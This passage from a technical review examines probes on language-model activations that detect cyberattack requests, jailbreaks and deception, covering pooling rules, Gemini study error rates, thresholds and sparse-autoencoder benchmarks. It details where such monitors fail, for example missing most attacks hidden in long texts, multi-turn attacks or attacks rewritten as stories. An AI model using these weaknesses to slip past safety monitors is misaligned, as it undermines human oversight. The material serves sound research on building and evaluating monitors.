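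He and colleagues say their rule requires several windows to support a flag. But the windows overlap, so a single stray token appears in 16 of them and could account for all eight of the highest scores. The gain may come more from how the rule and the penalty affect training than from filtering out isolated tokens when the probe is used. The gain was also specific to certain texts, the conversations about dangerous weapons, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. On the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, which average about 300 tokens, the method trailed the strongest baseline by up to 1.4% on some models.

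### Attention probes and MultiMax

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two directions, q and v, and its score is

score = Σ_t a_t (v·x_t), where a_t = e^(q·x_t) / Σ_j e^(q·x_j)

The value v·x_t is the token's evidence about the label, and the weight a_t determines how much that evidence counts. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean of the values. The softmax probe is simpler and uses one direction for both the value and the weight, so tokens with higher scores get more weight. Both probes are nonlinear because their weights depend on the activations, so the pooled score is not a fixed weighted sum of the activations' coordinates.

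McKenzie and colleagues found that attention pooling worked best overall in development, but only slightly better than the softmax and the mean. The softmax did slightly better on the final test sets, and the mean did best with few training examples. In EleutherAI's experiments, an attention probe with eight heads, meaning eight pairs of q and v whose outputs are added, beat the mean on most datasets, while a probe with one head had mixed results. The eight-head probe also learned a preference for earlier or later tokens, so it could in principle have copied the last-token rule exactly. It still did not clearly beat that rule on the datasets where the rule did well, which suggests that the extra flexibility made the probe harder to train.

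Learned weights can emphasise the wrong tokens. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that averaging over tokens classified stories poorly, probably because it included too many uninformative tokens, but that softmax pooling often put too much weight on a single token. McKenzie and colleagues show a conversation in which "jammer" had a high value for high stakes, but the attention probe put most weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

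Attention probes also have trouble with length. In the earlier example, suppose q·x_t is 3 at the ten harmful tokens and 0 everywhere else. Each harmful token then gets e³ (about 20) times the weight of a harmless one.

| Length of text | Share of weight on the ten harmful tokens | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 69% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 17% | 0.0 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.2% | −0.99 |

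Training on texts of about 100 tokens doesn't push a probe to learn a larger difference in weight between attack tokens and harmless ones, because a smaller one already works. At 100,000 tokens, the harmless tokens together outweigh the attack, and the probe behaves much like averaging the token scores.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in the Gemini study mentioned in the previous section, avoids this by replacing each head's weighted average with a maximum:

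score = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Here v_h is the value direction of head h, and y_t is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Adding harmless tokens to a text can never lower this score but can raise it, so longer texts have more chances of a false alarm. If a harmless text of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is nine. If the windows were independent, the chance of having no false alarms in the text would be e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000. Keeping false alarms to 1% of such texts would require a rate of about 1 in 9 million per window. False alarms tend to cluster in real texts, so fewer texts would have one, but taking the maximum over a long text still requires a much lower false-alarm rate per window than taking it over a short text.

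The maximum of rolling means attention probe computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and takes the highest average as the score for the whole text. Harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute an attack, and a stray token causes a false alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. They trained the probes almost entirely on short texts, using 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They took activations from the layer halfway through the model, trained each probe with 100 different seeds, and reported results for the seed that scored best on validation data.

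The test data was much more varied. The harmless texts included 33,132 short ordinary prompts and 812 coding prompts padded with software repositories, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. There were also two sets of hard negatives, which are legitimate security questions or conversations that resemble attacks. The harmful texts came in five sets:

- 918 short attack requests
- 1,718 attack requests placed inside long code
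- 320 conversations that become malicious over several turns
- 17,108 attack requests altered with known jailbreaks
- 431 attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story

A single weighted error combines the results. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5 and false positives on hard negatives a weight of 2. The published totals match a calculation that first averages the rates within each of these three groups. For the mean-pooled linear probe, the averages are 0.775%, 58.84% and 9.805%:

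(50 × 0.775 + 5 × 58.84 + 2 × 9.805) / 57 ≈ 6.2%

These weights favour detectors that rarely flag ordinary users' prompts. Missing every long attack would add only 1.75 points to a probe's error, the same as an extra four percentage points of false positives on long ordinary prompts.

The table shows most of the classifiers, ordered by weighted error. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
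|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention probe, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.5 | 1.85 | 8.12 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
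| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 38.14 |

The results on long texts fit the two worked examples. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, and the ordinary attention probe missed 87.88%, although both caught most short ones. With the EMA, the linear probe missed 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.01% of short ones. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

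The rolling attention probe kept both errors low. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments over the version that switches to MultiMax, because that version's results varied much more. The ordinary attention probe did slightly better than either when its training data included long texts, but training it that way took 22 times as much compute.

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and rediscovered MultiMax. The scores used to rank these designs took into account errors on some long texts. The other probes also depended on long texts to some extent, since the validation data used to choose their seeds and thresholds contained 631 of them. The study therefore shows that a probe can handle long texts without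 being trained on them, but it doesn't show that such a probe can be developed without any long examples.

The other test sets were harder. The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% and 20.65%. The probe did better than Gemini on known jailbreaks, missing 2.41% against 8.74%, and flagged fewer of the hard negatives. Some of these sets are small. The rates for multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1 in 61, so a five-point difference there is about three conversations.

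In Kramár and colleagues' table, the rolling attention probe with MultiMax, at 2.50%, beats Flash-Lite but not Flash at 2.04% or Pro at 2.21%. This contradicts their statement that the probe "outperforms all LLMs". The statement may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that weighting, two other rolling attention probes, at 0.87% and 0.88%, beat Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The ranking changes partly because a probe's threshold can be adjusted to suit the weights, whereas the prompted models give a fixed yes or no. The confidence intervals are also wide. Overall, the results suggest that the best probes come close to the two stronger Gemini models on this measure.

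### How much of the gain comes from pooling

None of the leading probes in the Gemini study is linear. The attention, rolling attention and AlphaEvolve probes all pass each activation through a small neural network before pooling. The only two linear probes in the table pool with the mean and the exponential moving average (EMA). The table does not include a linear probe with a maximum of rolling means, which would have shown how much a better pooling method helps by itself.

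The linear baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on nine public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, where the test texts resemble the training texts. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.951 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression on the same datasets. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. If the same settings weakened the linear probes in the cyberattack study, a well-trained linear probe would have an error below 6.18%. Poor training does not explain the 99.13% miss rate on long attacks, though, because the settings suited the attention probe and it failed in nearly the same way.

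On the public datasets, the best attention probe reached a median of 0.983, which was 0.032 higher than a properly fitted linear probe. Part of that advantage probably comes from the attention probe's neural network. On a dataset about everyday morality, the attention probe scored 0.94, compared with 0.86 in earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the added network explains the difference. A tuned linear probe therefore gives up fairly little when texts are short and similar to the training data, but replacing the mean is essential when they are very long, whichever classifier scores the tokens.

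### Thresholds when harmful texts are rare

After pooling, the operator still has to choose a threshold. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, depends on how common harmful texts are:

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of texts that are harmful, D is the share of harmful texts that the detector catches, and F is the false positive rate. In the earlier example, 100 chats in a million are harmful. If a detector catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or 1 harmless chat in 10,500.

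The selected probe from the Gemini study flagged about 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and caught 91.4% of short attacks. At the same rate of harmful chats, about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. That is far too low for a system that refuses every flagged request, but it may be good enough for a first filter that sends them to a check that uses more compute.

One way to choose the threshold is to fix the share of ordinary traffic that the detector may flag, which requires no harmful examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calibrates its classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the final system, which combines a probe with a second classifier, flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. If 100 of every million queries were harmful, at most one flag in five would be correct.

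A threshold set on short texts may not hold for long ones. The false positive rate of the linear probe with the EMA, for example, rose from about 1% on short texts to 13.55% on long ones. The operator therefore needs to check the rate separately on texts of different lengths, with enough examples of each. If a detector flags none of n harmless texts, its actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless texts with no flags. The Gemini study had 812 long harmless prompts, so a single flag would give a rate of 0.12%.

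The probes that McKenzie and colleagues built had an average AUROC above 0.91, but the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. To give low false positive rates more weight, Cunningham and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. Rates below 1% take up half of the horizontal axis in this version, compared with a hundredth in an ordinary AUROC.

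## Benchmarks of probes against sparse autoencoder features

A detector can use sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of raw activations, with the same choices of pooling rule and threshold. Three groups compared the two inputs in early 2025, and in each comparison a linear probe on raw activations usually did better. In 2026, a new SAE design did only marginally better than older ones on one of these benchmarks, and the two inputs performed about equally in a separate test on deception.

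### How to build an SAE probe

Kantamneni and colleagues set out a recipe that later studies have reused. They take the activation of a text's last token at one layer and pass it through the SAE's encoder, which returns one number z_j for each latent j. Most of these numbers are zero. For each latent, they compute the gap between its averages on the two classes of training examples:

gap_j = |average of z_j over positives − average of z_j over negatives|

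They keep the k latents with the largest gaps and fit a logistic regression to those alone. Its penalty applies to the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty) instead of their squares:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the trained probe may use fewer than k latents. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. With k = 16, an SAE probe has 17 parameters, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on the raw activation.

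Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that selecting latents by the difference between their class averages can favour a large but uninformative latent over a small, informative one, because latents have different scales. Suppose latent A is normally distributed, with an average of 52 on positive examples, 48 on negative ones and a standard deviation of 20 in both classes. Latent B is 2 on 90% of positives and 0 on every other example. The averages differ by 4 for A and 1.8 for B, so a probe with k = 1 would keep A, even though A has an AUROC of only 0.56 and B has 0.95. A larger k reduces this problem because the probe can keep both. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, Kantamneni and colleagues found that rescaling the latents before selection improved results only when k was below 32.

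Before their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tried the available Gemma Scope SAEs with several values of k. Dictionary size made little difference, but probes did better with a larger k and with SAEs that had more active latents per token. Tyagi and Heimersheim found something similar in spam detection, where an SAE with about 408 active latents per token beat one with 259, though the two also differed in dictionary size. The least sparse SAEs gave the best results, which is some evidence against the idea that sparsity helps a probe.

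### Why sparse features might help

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, so an SAE probe starts with less information than a probe on raw activations, usually called a dense probe in these studies. Researchers hope the latents make up for this by being better inputs. A dense probe for Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights to learn. With few examples, many different directions fit the labels, and most of them partly follow cues unrelated to the concept. If one latent already represents the concept, an SAE probe only has to identify it. A probe that uses only that latent should also keep working when the style or topic of the texts changes, because it ignores everything else.

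Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoder features in conditions where a dense probe is hard to train, because they did not expect one when data was plentiful, balanced and correctly labelled.

The argument is weaker even in principle when examples are extremely scarce. If 1,000 unrelated latents each fire on a random half of all texts, about two of them will perfectly separate five positive examples from five negative ones by chance (1,000 × 2/2¹⁰ ≈ 2). A bigger dictionary has more of these chance matches, and an SAE probe still needs enough examples to distinguish them from the right latent.

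### Adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options

A researcher who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score will make SAEs look better than they are, since some probes will do well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked whether someone who already has good classifiers would get better results by also trying SAE probes.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tests whether probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features improve on baselines across 113 datasets. For each dataset, the paper compares five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs. It selects the classifier with the highest validation AUROC and records its test AUROC, then repeats the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. The paper counts SAE probes as useful if adding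 them raises the test AUROC.

Adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner chooses from can also lower the test score, because validation scores are noisy. Suppose a dense probe has a true AUROC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.89, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A practitioner who picks the probe with the higher validation score will choose the SAE probe about 36% of the time, which lowers the expected AUROC from 0.90 to 0.896.

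| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Nothing | Slight decrease, with an SAE probe selected on 14 of 113 datasets |
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | No average improvement |
| Imbalanced classes | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0% to 50% | No average improvement |
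| Changed inputs | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Worse than logistic regression |

In the difficult conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on as many as 40 datasets, but average test scores did not rise. For the last two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. Validation data would have been an unreliable basis for choosing between probes, because flipped labels also corrupt the validation set and unaltered validation texts do not represent altered test texts. They also replicated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a different collection.

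### How pooling changed the win rate

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes. Unlike this one, it used the whole text. The researchers took the maximum value of each latent over all tokens, and did the same for each coordinate of the raw activation as a baseline.

Taking the maximum over tokens makes more sense for sparse autoencoder latents than for residual stream coordinates. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows how strongly its concept appeared anywhere in the text. A residual stream coordinate contains pieces of many concepts and is rarely zero. Taking each coordinate's maximum separately combines values from different tokens into a vector that may not resemble any activation the model produced. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly.

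In the first comparison, which used only the last token, SAE probes beat dense probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes instead used each latent's maximum over the text, they won on 19.6%. Their win rate fell to 8.7% when the dense baseline included an attention probe, which also uses every token, and the pooled or last-token version of each method was chosen on validation data.

These percentages represent very few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues say the pooled comparison covers 60 randomly chosen datasets, but the only total up to 60 that fits all three percentages is 46, with 1, 9 and 4 wins. If the total was 46, the better baseline removed five of the nine wins.

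Most of the apparent advantage of SAEs in this experiment therefore came from giving them access to more of the text than the probes had. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, takes the result as direct evidence that the choice of baseline matters, but cautions that pooling does not explain every disagreement between studies of SAE classifiers. Even the attention probe in this comparison was more basic than those Kramár and colleagues later tested on some of the same datasets.

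### A latent that fails in French

The poor results on changed inputs were the strongest evidence against the original hope, because ignoring irrelevant cues should have helped there. The eight altered datasets included harder versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment, texts translated into another language, and questions about historical figures whose names were altered or replaced with those of cartoon characters.

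One task was to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". One SAE latent appeared ideal because its description mentioned living rooms and its AUROC was 0.99 on the original test data. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent activated more strongly on the English version than on any other, and did not activate on the French one.

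From its description, the latent appeared to represent living rooms, but it actually represented something closer to the English words. A sparse probe that relies on such a latent has no other signals to use when the wording changes, whereas a dense probe can use many weaker signals, some of which may still work after translation.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether their SAE probes failed because they had picked up latents for irrelevant cues. For three of the altered tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest gaps and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them and OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for an entailment task. For a task about identifying politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the loss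 from changing the inputs, so the probes failed mainly because even the relevant latents generalised badly.

### Harmful requests with unseen jailbreaks

None of those eight datasets concerned safety. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether probes could recognise harmful intent when a user adds a jailbreak absent from the training data. The team used the chat-trained version of Gemma 2 9B and labelled requests by whether their intent was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused them.

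The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Four jailbreaks were added to the training requests, and two others were reserved for the test. The 3,850 test examples also came from different sources and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake.

Some examples contain dangerous text but ask the model to do something harmless with it, such as counting the words in training examples or putting the text into capitals in test examples. These are meant to stop a probe from succeeding by spotting dangerous words.

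The dense probe was close to perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent matched it, though the best came close in some cases. SAE probes with five or more latents nearly matched it but were generally still slightly worse. Sparse SAE probes were almost perfect on data like their training set but transferred worse to the new data than the dense probe did, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

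One possible explanation for the SAE probes' weaker performance was that Google DeepMind had trained the original SAEs on general text formatted as user prompts, without the chat model's own answers. Smith and colleagues trained them further on real chat responses, which clearly improved the single-latent probes, but the dense probe still performed better. Several variations on this extra training made no detectable difference.

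Another experiment tested whether the SAE was discarding information. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, x̂, instead of on the activation itself. Because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of latent directions d_j, the probe's score is

w·x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ(w·dⱼ) + constant

This is an SAE probe that can use every latent, and w determines each latent's weight. It generally did slightly worse than the dense probe, so the SAE had lost a little information that a linear probe could use. Using more latents cannot recover that information.

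The test was also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless texts, then removed those differences before training either kind of probe. Without this cleaning, the dense probe might have learned the formatting and done worse on new data. Smith and colleagues think simpler methods could have found the same differences. The experiment and other groups' negative results on other tasks led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

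### AxBench: 500 concepts at each site

Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team started with labels that people had defined, which an SAE might not represent as single latents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead started with descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE latents, using 500 for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have labelled SAE latents.

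The positive examples for each concept were responses by GPT-4o mini that included it, and the negative examples were ordinary responses without it. Each method had 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The test set also contained difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four sites.

| Method | AUROC |
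|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 |
| SAE latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 |
| PCA | 0.652 |

ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detecting a concept and making the model express it. A supervised steering vector is a direction that makes the positive responses more likely when added to the model's activations. The bag-of-words classifier uses only word counts, not activations. The top three methods did not differ significantly.

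The SAE score of 0.695 is for the latent whose description supplied the concept, chosen without using the training examples. When Wu and colleagues instead used those examples to pick the latent with the highest AUROC, the average rose to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a much better latent for the described concept than the one Neuronpedia had given that description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE results partly reflect poor labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

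The fairer comparison is therefore 0.917 against about 0.94. This still limits the SAE to one latent, while the linear probe can use every coordinate of the activation. Smith and colleagues found that using a few latents closed most of the gap on harmful intent, and the same might happen here.

The bag-of-words result suggests that the task was fairly easy, since simply counting words nearly matched the chosen SAE latent. AUROC makes the methods look closer than they would be in practice, though. Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and measured F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the four sites, the scores changed as follows:

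| Method | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Bag of words | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| SAE latent that supplied the concept | 0.74 | 0.28 |

When positives were rare, difference-in-means and the linear probe did much better than the bag of words. The latent that supplied the concept did worse than the bag of words, even though it is inactive on most text. These figures omit the latent chosen with training examples, which would have been a more useful comparison for a detector.

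### Newer sparse autoencoders

All three studies used SAEs from 2024, so better SAEs might change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduces an SAE that first learns a linear transformation of the activations, then uses the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the transformed activation. It beat the existing SAEs it was compared with on 36 classification tasks from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but the improvement was only marginal on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. A Matryoshka SAE, a 2024 design that learns general concepts before specific ones, did about as well at one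 layer and better at the other.

The experiments of Noroozi and colleagues do not establish their claim that improved SAEs, including theirs, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. They report that their SAE beats "dense activations" on SAEBench, but the classifier in that baseline could use at most 32 of the activation's 2,304 coordinates. There is no reason to expect individual coordinates to correspond to concepts, so this baseline is much weaker than an ordinary linear probe. Noroozi and colleagues also tested on the 113 datasets only with standard training data, not with scarce examples, wrong labels or changed inputs.

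Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, include a full dense probe but use an older SAE from Gemma Scope, with 131,072 latents. They compared raw activations with SAE latents for detecting deception in Gemma 2 27B, training on 1,000 examples from one dataset and testing on four others. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.50 on activations and 0.48 on latents, no better than chance. When they trained and tested on different halves of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, both averaged 0.77. The SAE seems to have preserved the signal without making it transfer better to other datasets.

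Small improvements in SAEs may also be hard to distinguish from random variation between runs on these benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the tests with different random seeds and found the version with 113 datasets the most reliable of those he examined. Even there, with k = 5, two SAEs must differ by about 0.8 percentage points in accuracy for a single run of each to separate them. When he trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each and tested them with k = 16, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

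### Layer and label objections

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because their dense baselines did best there, which may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. A model might represent a concept with a single latent at one layer and spread it over many at another. A dense probe can handle the second case by adding up many weak signals, but a sparse probe cannot. A fairer test would use validation data to choose the layer separately for each method and task.

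The AxBench results allow a partial check because they cover two layers of each model. With each method at its better layer, difference-in-means leads the chosen SAE latent by 0.948 to 0.924 on Gemma 2 2B and by 0.955 to 0.924 on Gemma 2 9B. These leads of 0.024 and 0.031 are about the same as the average of 0.025 over all four sites. The averages could still hide differences in the best layer between concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, chose which SAEs and values of k to keep by their average test scores, which gave the SAE probes a small advantage.

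Human-defined labels are also a problem because an SAE may have learned the model's own version of a concept such as harm, which may not match the human label. A commenter on the DeepMind results raised this objection and suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. That would test whether latents capture the concepts the model acts on.

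AxBench weakens this objection, because its concepts came from the SAE's own latents and supervised probes still outperformed the SAE. Poor descriptions of the latents make that result less clear, but synthetic data avoids this problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activations by adding up known feature directions, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together, and some can appear only when a more general one is present. The correct labels therefore come directly from the true features and don't depend on human definitions.

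The SAEs had 4,096 latents, and each latent was scored as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. It is unsurprising that the probes scored higher, since they were trained with labels and the SAEs were not. However, the data contained no mismatched labels or nonlinear features, so these cannot explain the SAEs' errors here.

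### What a perfect SAE could add

Marks made a more basic objection in his exchange with Nanda about the DeepMind results. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. On his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so a negative result provides little evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts.

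Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues write that they are now less sure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. Nanda nevertheless counts the size of the gap against SAEs, and says he would have been satisfied if they had done only slightly worse than probes.

On the synthetic data, a perfect SAE latent would have an F1 of 1, which is 0.026 above logistic regression's 0.974. Chanin also found that probe accuracy reaches its ceiling long before the SAE is perfect. On the same kind of data, probes with k = 16 were over 99% accurate at detecting single features for almost every SAE he trained, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

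Good probe results are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which key parts keep their random starting values throughout training. According to Chanin, these versions matched the fully trained SAEs on sparse probing. Apparently, a large enough set of random features can contain enough useful ones for a classifier to pick out.

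Marks would consider a test fairer if people used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. The experiment in which o1 ranked latents by their descriptions comes close to this, but uses a language model instead of a person. The ranking improved AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, which is some evidence for his view. However, someone would have had to test the "living room" latent in French to understand it well enough to trust it.

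## Cases where sparse autoencoder features helped

Three studies report that classifiers trained on SAE latents beat classifiers trained on raw activations. They cover questions about biological weapons, toxic and harmful text, and personal data in customer messages. In each study, the raw-activation baseline had a weakness that could explain at least part of the gap. Latents have a better record at finding faults in datasets, and even researchers who have moved away from SAEs still recommend them for that. (Tillman and Mossing also report a favourable result for SAE features, which the next section covers.)

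### Translated and encoded prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained logistic regressions on latents and on raw activations from synthetic prompts to separate harmful questions about biological weapons from harmless ones. The gap between the two classifiers was largest on synthetic prompts that had been translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On that test set, the AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on human-written prompts.

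A gain on translated and encoded text is useful, since people disguise harmful requests this way. But two choices in the experiment favoured the latents. First, Bricken and colleagues tried only two pooling rules, the last token and the maximum over all tokens, and latents beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset only with the maximum. Taking the maximum suits latents but works poorly for raw coordinates, as the previous section explained. They suggest that attention-based pooling might improve both classifiers. Second, they trained the SAE on a mix with extra biology text, which improved its results on every dataset except the human-written one. A general-purpose SAE, such as those in Gemma Scope, would not have this advantage.

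This result seems to conflict with the finding that the "living room" latent stopped working in French. One possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues' classifier could draw on many latents. Max-pooling across tokens gave it about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as using only the last token, and some of these may work in other languages even if others respond only to English. The two studies also used different models and SAEs, so this explanation is only a guess.

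Another of their experiments weakens the case that the latents isolate the right concepts. A classifier trained on the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of each activation that the latents fail to explain, did about as well as one trained on the latents or the full activation. They hypothesize that the L1 penalty in SAE training makes latent values too small. If a latent should be 5 and the SAE outputs 4, one unit of that latent's direction stays in the error, where a classifier can still detect it. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the error classifier's prediction to the latents closed the gap.

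Bricken and colleagues describe all this work as preliminary. They call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters more than the specific benefits of latents.

### Toxic and harmful text

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used latents from Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the whole dictionary, so the classifier used only which latents appeared in the text. On toxicity in several languages, this method reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, while a linear probe on the last token reached 0.80 to 0.85. Keeping only the latents that differed most between classes, as Kantamneni and colleagues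 do, gave 0.75 to 0.80.

Here the classifier on latents used every token, while the probe used only the last one. An insult in the middle of a message may have little effect on the last activation, so a linear probe on the average activation, or an attention probe, would have been a fairer comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues make the same objection to the single-token baseline. They also tried replacing latent values with 0 or 1 in their own experiments and found no significant benefit. In one of Gallifant and colleagues' charts, the baseline is an average over three models of different sizes, so the larger models' lead over it may partly reflect their size.

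The study's evidence is mixed on whether latents carry over better between languages. Classifiers trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower in F1 on other languages. When training and test languages differed, the full set of latents gave the highest peak scores, but its scores varied the most and were lower on average than those from a selection of 10 to 50 latents. The last-token probe never reached the highest scores but was more consistent.

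Gallifant and colleagues also used latents to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly, and the latents again generally beat the last-token probe. Latents from the 2B model predicted the 9B model's success nearly as well as the 9B model's own, and sometimes better. Since the 2B latents are computed without the 9B model, the classifier was probably relying on how difficult the question looked.

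### Personal data in customer messages

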